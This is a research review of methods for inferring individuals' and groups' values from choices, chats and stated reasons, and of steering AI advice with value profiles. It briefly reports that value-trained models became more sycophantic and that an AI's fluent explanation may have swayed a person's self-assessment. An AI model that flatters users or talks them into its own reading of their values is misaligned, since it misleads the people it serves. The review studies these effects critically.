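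In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers trained one agent on each group's moves. To measure how much each agent had learned to value sharing, they divided the average reward it assigned to sharing an onion by the average reward it assigned to cooking with it. This ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants, and it stayed higher in six new kitchens with different layouts, so the agent had learned something more general than a route to the counter. But no people played in the new kitchens, so the study can't show whether the agents acted there as members of the two groups would have.

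The bigger problem is inferring a culture's values from a group average. The two groups overlapped heavily. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant only about 61% of the time. Ethnicity, gender, age and politics together explained just 8% of the variation in sharing. The gender effect was twice as large as the ethnic one, with men sharing more, so Oliveira and colleagues could as easily have trained separate agents for men and women.

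The difference between the ethnic groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second, everyone switched to the harder side, and the computer-controlled cook helped half of the participants. Those who had received help shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first. This change, after one minute of help, was larger than the cultural difference that the agents were meant to learn. Skill may also affect the results. Because the measure divides onions by soups, a slow cook who shares one onion looks more generous than a fast cook who does the same.

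### Learning what a value means

Researchers chose the features for all of these models, deciding, for example, that an onion on the counter mattered or that a doctor should count separately from a man. An agent meant to respect "comfort" or "fairness" must also identify which options are more comfortable or fairer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that simultaneously learns what each value means and how different groups rank the values.

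It needs two sets of comparisons. One says which of two options better serves a particular value, for example which train journey is more comfortable. The other says which option each person would choose overall. A neural network for each value learns to score the options, and everyone shares these scores. Each group has its own weights, which the algorithm multiplies by the scores to predict choices. It then repeats two steps:

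1. It puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's choices.
2. It adjusts the networks and the weights to fit the comparisons better, giving priority to the meanings of the values.

The algorithm also occasionally adds or removes a group at random, in case it has settled on a poor division. It gives priority to meanings because it could otherwise redefine "comfort" as whatever people happened to choose, and would then predict their choices well without having learned anything about comfort.

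Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each said which of two routes they would take, for nine pairs of routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values mattered. The algorithm matched 80.7% of the choices with one set of weights for everybody, and 84.5% with a separate set for each of three groups.

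| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% | 16% |

The last two columns show the most encouraging result. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, yet it put many of the business travellers in the group that wanted to save time. The gain in accuracy is small, though, at about one more correctly predicted choice for every three travellers. The researchers also seem to have measured the fit on the same choices that the algorithm learned from, and using more groups nearly always improves the fit in that case.

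The test provides even less evidence about learning what values mean, because no traveller said which routes were comfortable. The researchers generated the comfort comparisons with a rule that counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. The algorithm reproduced the rule perfectly, which shows only that it can learn a definition someone else has written. In 28% of the comparisons the rule gave no answer, so the algorithm's comfort scores were unconstrained there. When the algorithm had one set of weights for everyone, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it was adjusting the unconstrained scores to fit people's choices, which giving priority to meanings was supposed to prevent.

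A 2026 follow-up, the source of the scoring formula in the clinic example, extends the approach from single choices to sequences of actions. For moral values, the crucial experiment would be to ask people directly which of two options is fairer, then check whether they agree enough to share one definition of fairness.

### Choices without consequences

Almost none of the choices behind these models cost anyone anything.

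| Study | Who chose | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley and colleagues, simulation | Simulated players | Nothing |
| Stanley and colleagues, prediction test | Four programmed characters | Nothing |
| Stanley and colleagues, final experiment | 73 students, paid in course credit | Points in a game |
| Kim and colleagues | Visitors to a website | Imaginary deaths |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 300 people, paid about $2 | Points in a game |
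| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 388 travellers | Imaginary train journeys |

A person who chooses on a website to send their car into a wall to save a child risks nothing. The choice shows what they think is right, but they might not do it with their own family in the car. The weights are best read as people's views about what should happen in these dilemmas. For some purposes, such as setting a policy for all self-driving cars, those views may be what a designer wants.

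The big advantage of hypothetical choices is that researchers control the options. Kalimeri and colleagues recorded real behaviour but did not know what else each person might have done with the time. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because inverse inference depends on knowing the alternatives people had in mind, and researchers know less about those alternatives the closer they get to ordinary life.

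### Empty wallets and old habits

Choices are also limited by things other than values. If someone buys the cheapest ticket because she can't afford any other, her choice doesn't show how she weighs cost against comfort. A model that assumes she could have bought the expensive ticket will count her choice as evidence that she cares about money. Budgets may have affected the Swiss data in this way, since average household income was 9% below the overall mean in the cost group and 10% above it in the time group. Some business travellers may also have imagined their employer paying. Some of the differences that the algorithm classifies as value systems may therefore be differences in budget.

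Habits cause a similar error. Suppose Tom takes the same train 8 times out of 10, and familiarity alone adds 1 to the train's weighted difference. His choices imply a weighted difference of 1.39, but only 0.39 of that is due to the train's features. Without the habit, he would take the train about 60% of the time. A model that ignores habit will greatly overestimate how much he likes the train's features. People's choices are most informative when a habit breaks, for instance after they move house or when their usual train is cancelled.

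In principle, a model can allow for both problems by removing options the person couldn't afford and adding a term for habit. But an agent that sees only the purchases usually has to guess which options were affordable and how strong the habit is, just as it has to guess what Nadia expects in return. Each guess changes the estimated values, and the agent may not be able to tell from the purchases alone which guess is wrong.

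### When the group speaks for the person

Group averages are most useful when an agent knows little about someone, which is also when they are most likely to become stereotypes. In the earlier example, the model gave Ravi a weight of 0.76 on saving children, although his own answers suggested −0.2. Eight answers are a very noisy guide, so 0.76 would be the better guess for most people in Ravi's position. But it may be badly wrong for Ravi himself, and the model would need many more of his answers to correct it.

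Oliveira and colleagues argue that an agent should pick up the values of the community it works in, as a child does. This is reasonable for customs that nearly everyone in a community shares, but much less so for generosity, which varied a lot between individuals and only slightly between the study's two groups. An agent that shared more onions with a Latino user's neighbours than with a White user's would often be wrong about the user, and would treat people differently because of their ethnicity.

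Groups based on people's own choices, like those in the Swiss study, are a better starting point, because Ravi would join people who answer as he does instead of people who live near him. But with only nine choices per traveller, some people will still end up in the wrong group by chance, and the comfort group's weights failed to predict about one in seven of its members' choices. An agent can reduce the harm from these errors by treating the group's weights as a first guess, relying more on the person's own choices as they accumulate, and asking the person when the two point to different actions.

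## Can a system work out one person's values from what they say?

So far, systems can do this only roughly. In the most detailed test, a language model read about a month of each person's chats and then predicted their answers to a values questionnaire. Its predictions came within one point on a six-point scale nearly two-thirds of the time, but it was much worse at detecting who cared more than others about a particular value. People also show different values in different relationships, and they never mention many of the things they care about.

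### From messages to a profile

A single labelled sentence is weak evidence of its author's values, because the author may be joking or quoting someone. Researchers therefore combine many sentences from each person. For example, the 2023 paper *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* describes value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users based on 11.4 million comments, or about 600 per user. Users with dissimilar profiles disagreed more, but only under specific conditions.

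The moral words people use only partly predict their values. Trager and colleagues describe a 2021 study that compared people's Facebook updates with their moral foundations scores. People who scored higher on care, fairness or purity used more words from that foundation's list, but this wasn't true of authority or loyalty. Methods that used all of a person's words, including those with no moral content, predicted the scores better. Some newer methods therefore look beyond moral language. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) proposes using a language model to break someone's writing into short statements of how they see things, scoring each statement for values, and combining the scores.

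The combining step has to deal with topics that never come up. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, split a person's chat history wherever two hours passed without a message. For each stretch of conversation, a language model (Gemma 3 27B) rates the person from 1 to 5 on each of Schwartz's ten values, or answers "no data" if the conversation contains no evidence either way. It also estimates, from 0 to 100, how much the conversation reveals overall (insight) and how clearly it shows each value (confidence). Each rating then has the weight

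weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100

and the profile is the weighted average. Suppose Sam has three conversations with his sister, and the model rates them for universalism:

| Conversation | Rating | Insight | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument about refugees | 5 | 90 | 80 | 0.74 |
| Jokes about a vegetarian cousin | 2 | 40 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Dinner plans | No data | 10 | – | – |

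Sam's score is 4.5. If the model instead treated not mentioning a value as opposing it, and gave the dinner plans a 1 with a confidence of 50, twenty such conversations would lower his score to 1.8. This could realistically happen, because most messages are about things like dinner. When Koo and colleagues left out the "no data" option in early trials, models gave low ratings to values that people hadn't discussed.

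### A month of chats with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a human friend. The participants came from the researchers' own networks. On average, they were 23 years old and sent about 159 messages over 24 days. Day's basic instructions didn't mention values. But a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned the sessions, and one version of its instructions was to work out the person's core motivations, fears and values. The chats may therefore have been more revealing than ordinary small talk.

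Participants also filled in the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three items for each of the nineteen refined values. They then judged the AI in three ways during a long interview.

The first test was whether the AI could identify the topics in participants' chats. Participants explored a map of these topics, about 110 per person, arranged by areas of life such as work and family. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that their map was accurate. This shows that the AI could summarise what they had talked about, which is easier than inferring their values.

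The second was embodiment, in which the AI wrote four answers to each of five questions, two set by the researchers and three that participants themselves would ask to get to know someone. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the AI had produced it.

| Basis for the AI's answer | Wealth and its duties | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
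|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Their questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Answers based on nineteen questionnaire scores were rated almost as highly as answers based on a month of conversation. Some of the chats' small advantage probably comes from style, because the ratings covered both the content of an answer and its wording, and one participant recognised her exact words. Answers based on random scores received ratings near the middle of the scale, and some participants found them agreeable enough to fit almost anyone.

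In the third test, on explanation, the AI answered all 57 questionnaire items as if it were the participant and gave its reasons, which participants could read next to their own answers.

### How well the predictions matched

The AI's prediction matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and was within one point 64% of the time. Across values, predicted and self-reported scores correlated at about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. Both results overstate how well the AI worked out one person's values, because people's values are often similar. Most people rate helping those close to them above being rich, so a program that gave everyone the same typical profile would also get many answers nearly right.

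Weighted kappa, a stricter measure that gives partial credit for near misses, averages only about 0.25 over the nineteen values. The last column below shows the internal consistency of participants' own answers.

| Value | Within one point | Kappa | Consistency of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Stimulation | 62% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
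| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Power through wealth | 49% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Self-direction in thought | 75% | 0.01 | 0.18 |

A high rate of near misses can be misleading. For self-direction in thought, the AI's predictions were within one point of people's ratings three-quarters of the time, yet its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everyone rates thinking for themselves highly and the AI predicted high ratings for nearly everyone, so its predictions didn't capture how people differed.

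Part of the problem is the questionnaire. If answers to the three items on a value barely correlate, their average is mostly noise. With a consistency of 0.18, even perfect estimates of people's true scores would correlate with their questionnaire scores at only about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18). Seven of the nineteen values had a consistency below the usual minimum of 0.70, although 20 rather similar young people are too few to measure consistency well.

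Participants pointed out other weaknesses in the questionnaire. One had misread the items about leadership and preferred the AI's answers to her own. A Korean participant thought people from her country tend to choose the middle of the scale. Another hesitated to say she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because it might make her sound like a Republican. A mismatch can therefore result from an error by the AI or a problem with the questionnaire, and the scores alone don't show which.

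The AI tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition, much as models in the Russian study overstated openness to change and understated conservation. Yun and colleagues suspect that the models' training data caused these errors. The choice of topics could also explain them, since only 6% of the topics in the chats concerned culture, and students talking about their studies and hobbies have little reason to mention family customs.

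Unlike *Value Faces*, this system had to score every item, and it sometimes assumed that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. It gave one man a 2 for national security because the subject hadn't come up, but he gave himself a 5. It also read too much into small details. It gave another man a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch as part of its evidence, but he gave himself a 5. Letting the model decline to answer would be an easy improvement to test.

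### Convinced, or accurately described?

After the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. Yun and colleagues treat these answers as evidence of how people perceive the AI, not of how accurate it is. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their own values, one from their questionnaire and one from the AI's predictions, 15 of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart described them better. Those 15 must include at least 8 of the 13 who agreed that AI can understand human values.

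The AI's explanations could also change people's minds. The man who had given national security a 5 read that it was "not really something I think about" and agreed. He may have realised that his first answer was only what a good citizen is supposed to say, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him that he didn't care about something he did care about. The study can't show which happened. If he had filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, his answers would probably have matched the AI's more closely whether or not its prediction was right.

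A harder test would show people their own profile alongside another participant's, with equally fluent reasons for both. The study included charts and answers designed to be the opposite of the person's own, but those are easy to reject. Someone who can't tell their own profile from a similar student's has been convinced by a profile that doesn't describe them accurately. People may also reject an accurate description because it is unflattering.

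### Different values for different people

Day saw only one side of each participant. *Value Faces* examines how much the values people express vary between relationships. Eighteen people, half of them under 20, contributed 79 real chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. Koo and colleagues made a separate profile for each relationship and tested whether the value ratings alone could show which relationship a new conversation came from. The ratings identified the correct relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. Accuracy was above chance for 16 of the 18 people.

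Participants recognised many of these differences. Before seeing their profiles, they rated statements such as "I show more achievement towards my adviser than towards my friends." When they gave an opinion either way, it matched the system's finding 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The statements covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones is probably lower.

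Much of the variation comes from the purpose of each relationship. One man expressed strong achievement values in a group for finishing video games as fast as possible. Another expressed stronger power values and weaker benevolence values in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. The system also missed private meanings. It gave a man a low universalism rating for a joke with his mother, and a running joke about *The Exorcist* made another participant's chats seem threatening and religious.

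These findings show that a profile from one relationship is a biased sample. Suppose Mina's achievement score is 4.5 in 40 conversations with her adviser and 2.5 in 10 with her family. Pooling the conversations gives 4.1, and averaging the two relationships gives 3.5. The pooled figure mostly reflects whom she texts most often, and either figure could differ from how much she values achievement. The findings are still compatible with people having stable values, since Schwartz's theory allows for a person to hold a value everywhere but express it only where it is relevant. One participant noticed that he cared much more about achievement than his chats suggested.

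Koo and colleagues go further and argue that expressed values shouldn't automatically count as a noisy measure of an underlying trait. They treat each profile as a description of one relationship, and none as more authentic than another. This is sensible if the aim is to help Mina see how she comes across to her adviser. But an agent acting for her in a new situation needs some estimate of what she cares about overall. The best candidates are the values that score high in every relationship, and one participant read her own profiles this way.

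### Choices and the reasons for them

Another way to fill gaps in what people say is to combine their words with their choices. Inferring values from choices alone often leaves several explanations open, and a stated reason may help to choose between them. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tested this on a 2020 Dutch consultation on energy policy. Each of 1,376 residents divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 reasons. Annotators labelled the values in these reasons, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

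A value counts as linked to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons given for that policy mention it. Everyone starts with the same links, and some of the rules then remove links to fit the individual. When a person's choices conflict with their stated reasons, the reasons take priority. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate, so it should appear in the reasons they give.

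Suppose Femke gives 60 points to "the municipality takes the lead" because someone has to be in charge (leadership). She gives the other 40 to "residents do it themselves" because people should make their own decisions (self-determination). Both policies are linked to all five values.

| Rule | How it works | Femke's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Each value gets the points of every policy linked to it | All five tied at 100 |
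| Reasons only | Count the reasons that mention each value | Leadership and self-determination tied, then the rest |
| Tie-breaker | Where choices leave a tie, put a value she mentioned above one she didn't | Same as reasons only |
| Reasons over choices | If a value she mentioned for a policy ranks below one she didn't, unlink the higher one from that policy | All five still tied |
| Reasons across policies | If she mentions different values for two policies, unlink each from the policy she didn't mention it for | Three unmentioned values at 100, leadership 60, self-determination 40 |
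| Combination | Apply the last rule, then reasons over choices, then the tie-breaker | Leadership 60, self-determination 40, the rest 0 |

The combination gives the most sensible result, because it takes the relevant values from her reasons and their order from her points. Comparing reasons across policies is a bad rule by itself, since it lowers the values she mentioned.

To check the rankings, two evaluators who were familiar with the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combination matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did nearly as well as the combination, and comparing reasons across policies did slightly worse than choices alone.

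This is weaker support for combining the two than it seems. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (a kappa of 0.25), and they were reading the same reasons that the better methods favour. Choices alone were also a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six policies, so ranking values by choices alone put it first, or joint first, for everybody. On average, about half of people's points went to the two policies that Femke chose, and those points don't show which of the five values matters more. Choices might have done much better with more carefully designed options.

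### Whom to ask

When someone's choices conflict with their reasons, the software may have misinterpreted the reasons, or the person may really be inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose asking people directly, starting with those whose values are ranked most differently based on their choices than based on their reasons. The distance between the two rankings is the sum of the differences for each pair of values, which are 2 if the order is reversed and 1 if the pair is tied in only one ranking. With five values, the distance can range from 0 to 20.

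They tested this strategy in a simulation, using annotators' existing labels in place of participants' answers. They first trained a classifier to label values in the Dutch reasons given by 10% of the available participants, then used the strategy to pick another 5% of people in each of five rounds. The classifier came close to its best F1 of 0.64 after training on about 30% of the reasons. But it did about equally well when the researchers picked people at random, or picked the reasons for which it made its least confident predictions.

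A large distance between the two rankings often means that a person wrote little, rather than that their reasons conflict with their choices. The strategy tended to choose people who had written few reasons, because a ranking based on few reasons consists mostly of ties. Femke's two rankings are 6 points apart, although nothing she wrote contradicts her choices. Counting only reversed pairs would identify real contradictions better. People who had written little could get a different question, such as whether anything else mattered to them.

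How the software asks probably matters too. The man who changed his mind about national security did so after reading the AI's explanation. If an agent asks Femke, "Is it right that you don't care much about this?", the question may be part of why she says yes. The agent would learn more by asking what matters to her before showing her its interpretation.

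## How can an AI agent use a model of someone's values?

An agent with a profile of someone's values can tailor its advice to the profile, or treat the profile as a guess and check it before acting. Researchers can now steer a language model so that its advice expresses a person's values more closely, but in the main test of this, they didn't ask the people whether the advice suited them. Checking is worthwhile when the answer could change what the agent does and a mistake would be hard to undo.

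### From nineteen scores to two targets

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that takes a person's questionnaire scores on Schwartz's nineteen refined values and subtracts the person's average from each. When the person asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each value's adjusted score by its relevance and picks the two values with the highest products.

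Suppose Hana asks whether to leave a steady job for a friend's start-up. (The example uses Schwartz's broader value names.)

| Value | Hana's profile | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Security | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The targets are benevolence and achievement. Benevolence is only partly relevant, but it comes first because Hana cares about it so much. Security is central to the question but matters less to her than most values, so the system marks it as a low priority. If a question is purely factual, every relevance score is 0 and the model answers as usual.

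The rule can overstate how strongly someone holds a value. Hana's achievement score of 0.4 is close to her average, but the system tells the model that she "STRONGLY values" both targets. The rule could also select an irrelevant value. If she scored below her average on all but one of the relevant values, the rest would have negative products, and an irrelevant value, with a product of zero, would rank second. The formula, taken literally, would then direct the advice towards something unrelated to her question.

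### Prompts, activations and adapters

The simplest way to apply the targets is to put them in the prompt. The prompt names and defines the two target values and up to two low-priority ones, and instructs the model to prioritize the targets.

Activation steering shifts the model's internal activity while it writes. Yu and colleagues used a similar method with moral foundations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculated a direction for each value from pairs of short replies, only one of which expressed the value, and added that direction to the activity in several of the model's middle and later layers.

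The third method trains an adapter for each value. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights don't change. The training uses direct preference optimisation, which shows the model two replies to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred reply was always the one that expressed the value, and each value had about 137 such pairs.

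Prompting works with any model, while the other two methods need access to the model's internals. They also assume that the effects of two values add together, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that conflicting values might partly cancel out.

### How well the steering worked

The test used 1,501 invented scenarios, each setting two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used most of them to develop the methods and kept 132 for the final evaluation. They chose 152 very different profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and generated advice for every combination of these profiles and the 132 scenarios, or 20,064 answers per method.

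In one scenario, someone has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but their sister has newborn twins and older neighbours rely on them for medicine deliveries. For a person who put achievement and self-direction first, the unsteered model recommended staying at home, while all the versions that used the person's values recommended the residency.

A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The match in the table is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's profile, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. It would be 1 if the answer stressed the values in the person's own order, and about 0 if the ratings were unrelated to the profile. Another language model rated the logic from 1 to 5.

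| What the model was given | Match (Llama 3.1 8B) | Logic (Llama 3.1 8B) | Match (Qwen3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 | 0.08 |
| All nineteen values | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 |
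| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 |

Demographic details made almost no difference. The targeted prompt did better than the full profile, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute to selecting the values that matter for each question and contrasting them with less important ones. The contrast may explain most of the gain, because removing the low-priority values from the targeted prompt lowered its match from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as the full profile's. For Hana, telling the model to put security second may help more than leaving out the values that don't apply.

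The match was poorest for people who put self-enhancement first, meaning values such as power, wealth and achievement. The best method reached 0.41 for people whose top value was power over others and 0.61 for those who put nature first. But it raised the match more for the power group (by 0.45) than for the nature group (by 0.37). The model seems to respond to steering towards power about as readily as towards nature, but it starts much further from what power-minded people value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because it was trained to be cautious and considerate.

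Stronger steering also lowered the logic scores. Most stayed above 3, the score for "adequate", but Qwen3 fell to 2.74 with activation steering and a targeted prompt. Part of the drop may be because the language model judge penalizes self-interested advice. When 52 people rated a sample of the Llama answers, they scored the best-matching method 0.22 points below unsteered advice, compared with 0.56 points below for the language model. Since people also rated the steered advice lower, the judge's bias does not explain the whole drop.

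Training a model to express one value can have side effects that this evaluation would miss. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express each of 15 traits, such as empathy, honesty and humour. Training for one trait also strengthened related traits and sometimes contrasting ones, and every trait made the models more validating and sycophantic. These traits are not Schwartz's values, but an adapter for achievement could plausibly have a similar effect, and the agent might then call Hana's plan brilliant when she wanted to know whether it was sound.

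### Who judged the advice

In this evaluation, GPT models wrote the scenarios, labelled them and rated the answers. The 152 people had filled in their questionnaires for a separate study, and nobody asked them whether the advice suited them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided asking users because people might rate an answer on its style rather than its fit. That concern is fair, but without asking them, it is unclear whether better-matched advice is more useful.

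Fifty-one people checked the value ratings by reading answers from the unsteered model and from the targeted prompt. They rated the target values 4.44 out of 6 in the unsteered answers and 4.62 in the targeted ones. This difference is statistically significant but so small that a user might not notice it. The readers judged which values an answer expressed, not whether it fitted their own values, and they saw no answers from the methods that matched best.

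Situations like the residency are also rare in ordinary chatbot use. Among 10,000 opening requests from real conversations, a GPT model classified 92 as requests for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. More conflicts may come up later in a conversation.

### When asking beats acting

All these methods treat the profile as correct. An agent can instead stay unsure about what the person wants. The standard version of this approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) describe as a game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. This gives the robot a reason to learn those preferences and the person a reason to teach them.

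In their example, the person wants paperclips and staples in some proportion. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is somewhere between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. It can make 50 of each item or 90 of one. Their numbers give these average payoffs, before subtracting anything for the person's time:

| What the robot does | Average payoff |
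|---|---|
| Makes 90 of one item without asking | 45 |
| Makes 50 of each without asking | 50 |
| Asks which item the person wants more, then makes 90 of it | 67.5 |
| Leaves the choice to the person | 67.8 |

Asking is better than acting if the person's effort in answering subtracts less than 17.5 points. Letting the person make the whole decision gains only 0.3 points more than asking, because a person who wants the two items about equally would choose 50 of each. If the effort of answering subtracts 2 points and the effort of making the decision subtracts 5, the robot should ask.

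The robot can also learn by watching the person, who may then act differently in order to teach it. Suppose the person makes two items while the robot looks on, and a staple is worth 0.51 points to the person while the other item is worth θ = 0.49. Making two staples would give the person 1.02 points, compared with 1 for making one of each. But the robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. A sensible person therefore gives up 0.02 points at first to gain about 4 later. A robot using ordinary inverse inference, which assumes that people simply choose what is best for them at the time, would misread this kind of teaching.

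Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the robot has no further chance to learn, it should act on its average estimate of θ. Relying on a single profile can therefore be reasonable when nobody is available to answer questions, but it is harder to justify in a conversation, where the agent could ask.

### Deciding whether to interrupt

An agent gains nothing by asking a question if every possible answer would lead to the same action. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule for agents. If one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, the agent should take it. If each possible preference can be satisfied but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints, since no answer about preferences would help. They also found that language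 models could choose the right kind of response and still produce an unusable question or proposal.

Even a useful question takes time to answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent compare the expected gain from a question with the effort of answering it, so it asks more readily about a medical diagnosis than about a casual game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that people can often correct a mistake afterwards. The agent should therefore compare asking first with acting and possibly being corrected later. Adding a song Hana dislikes to her playlist does little harm because she can skip it, but an agent that sends her resignation letter can't rely on a later correction.

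Hana's profile could also guide which questions the agent asks. It needs to ask about security only if a security score of −0.6 rather than 0.2 would change whether it recommends the start-up. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a similar idea with robots by aiming questions at the features the robot was uncertain about. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method of choosing questions. In a user study, telling people which features a question was about also helped the robot learn what they wanted.

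Agents that are uncertain about what a person wants now work beyond toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player wanted. The assistant cut a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158, and more of the house got built. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

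A house is an easier goal than a value because the player can see the plan and recognise a wrong block. The 2016 model assumes that people know what they want in the same way. Later research relaxes its assumptions one at a time:

- Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for people who don't choose perfectly.
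- Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study people who are still finding out what they like. Surprisingly, someone who chooses better alone may do worse with help, if their choices tell the robot less about what they have learned.
- *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change over time, but only along a course fixed before the interaction starts.

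That last condition is doubtful for values, because an agent's own explanations may change what people think they care about.

### One person or a group

Most people an agent meets have never filled in a values questionnaire, so it might use the profile of a group they belong to, although such profiles capture only average differences between groups. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes value profiles for 22 American demographic groups, built from 5% of the answers in an opinion survey. On most of the value dimensions tested, a model predicted a group's most common answers better when prompted with the group's value profile than with its name. So even when the target is a group, it seems better to describe its values than to rely on what a model associates with its name.

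A system can predict a group's typical answer correctly and still be wrong about individual members. Suppose three neighbours rate tradition at 2, 4 and 6. If a system predicts 4 for each of them, it matches the group's average but is wrong about two of the three people. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) sets out to test whether demographic profiles improve the fit to group averages by making individuals look more alike than they are.

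Country is an especially crude way to group people. *DVMap* (2026) reports that religion, income or occupation predicts some values much better than country does. It also reports that Americans' answers to nearly half of the World Values Survey's questions had an entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, above 1.0. An entropy of 1.0 is close to an even split on a question with three options, but still leaves a good deal of agreement on one with ten. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that grouping people by their answers produces clusters that cut across demographic groups.

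Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the number of groups as a trade-off between representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of people's choices that their group's value system reproduces, and it is highest when each person has their own value system. Conciseness is how much the two most similar groups disagree, and it falls to zero if they would always make the same choices. A planner comparing rail timetables has good reason to want a few distinct groups, but an agent with one user gains little from conciseness because storing nineteen numbers for each person takes almost no memory.

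### Named values or learned preferences

An agent can also adapt to someone without naming any values. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A system could learn similarly from one person's comparisons. It might then pick up concerns that no list of values includes, such as the sense of ownership that the moral foundations leave out.

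The drawback is that the person can't read what the system has learned. Hana can tell that a security score of −0.6 is wrong, but she can't check thousands of adjusted weights. Laidlaw and colleagues add that raters can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful replies, and that judging one reply at a time makes a model less likely to ask questions, because a question rarely looks like the best reply.

Named values should also carry over better to new situations, since Hana's benevolence score applies to questions unlike any she has answered. This advantage is small for a narrow, repeated task, because general values predict particular behaviour poorly. An agent that plans her meals would probably learn more from fifty of her dinners than from her universalism score. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't compare their method with a model trained on each person's past choices, so their results don't show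 which approach gives better advice.

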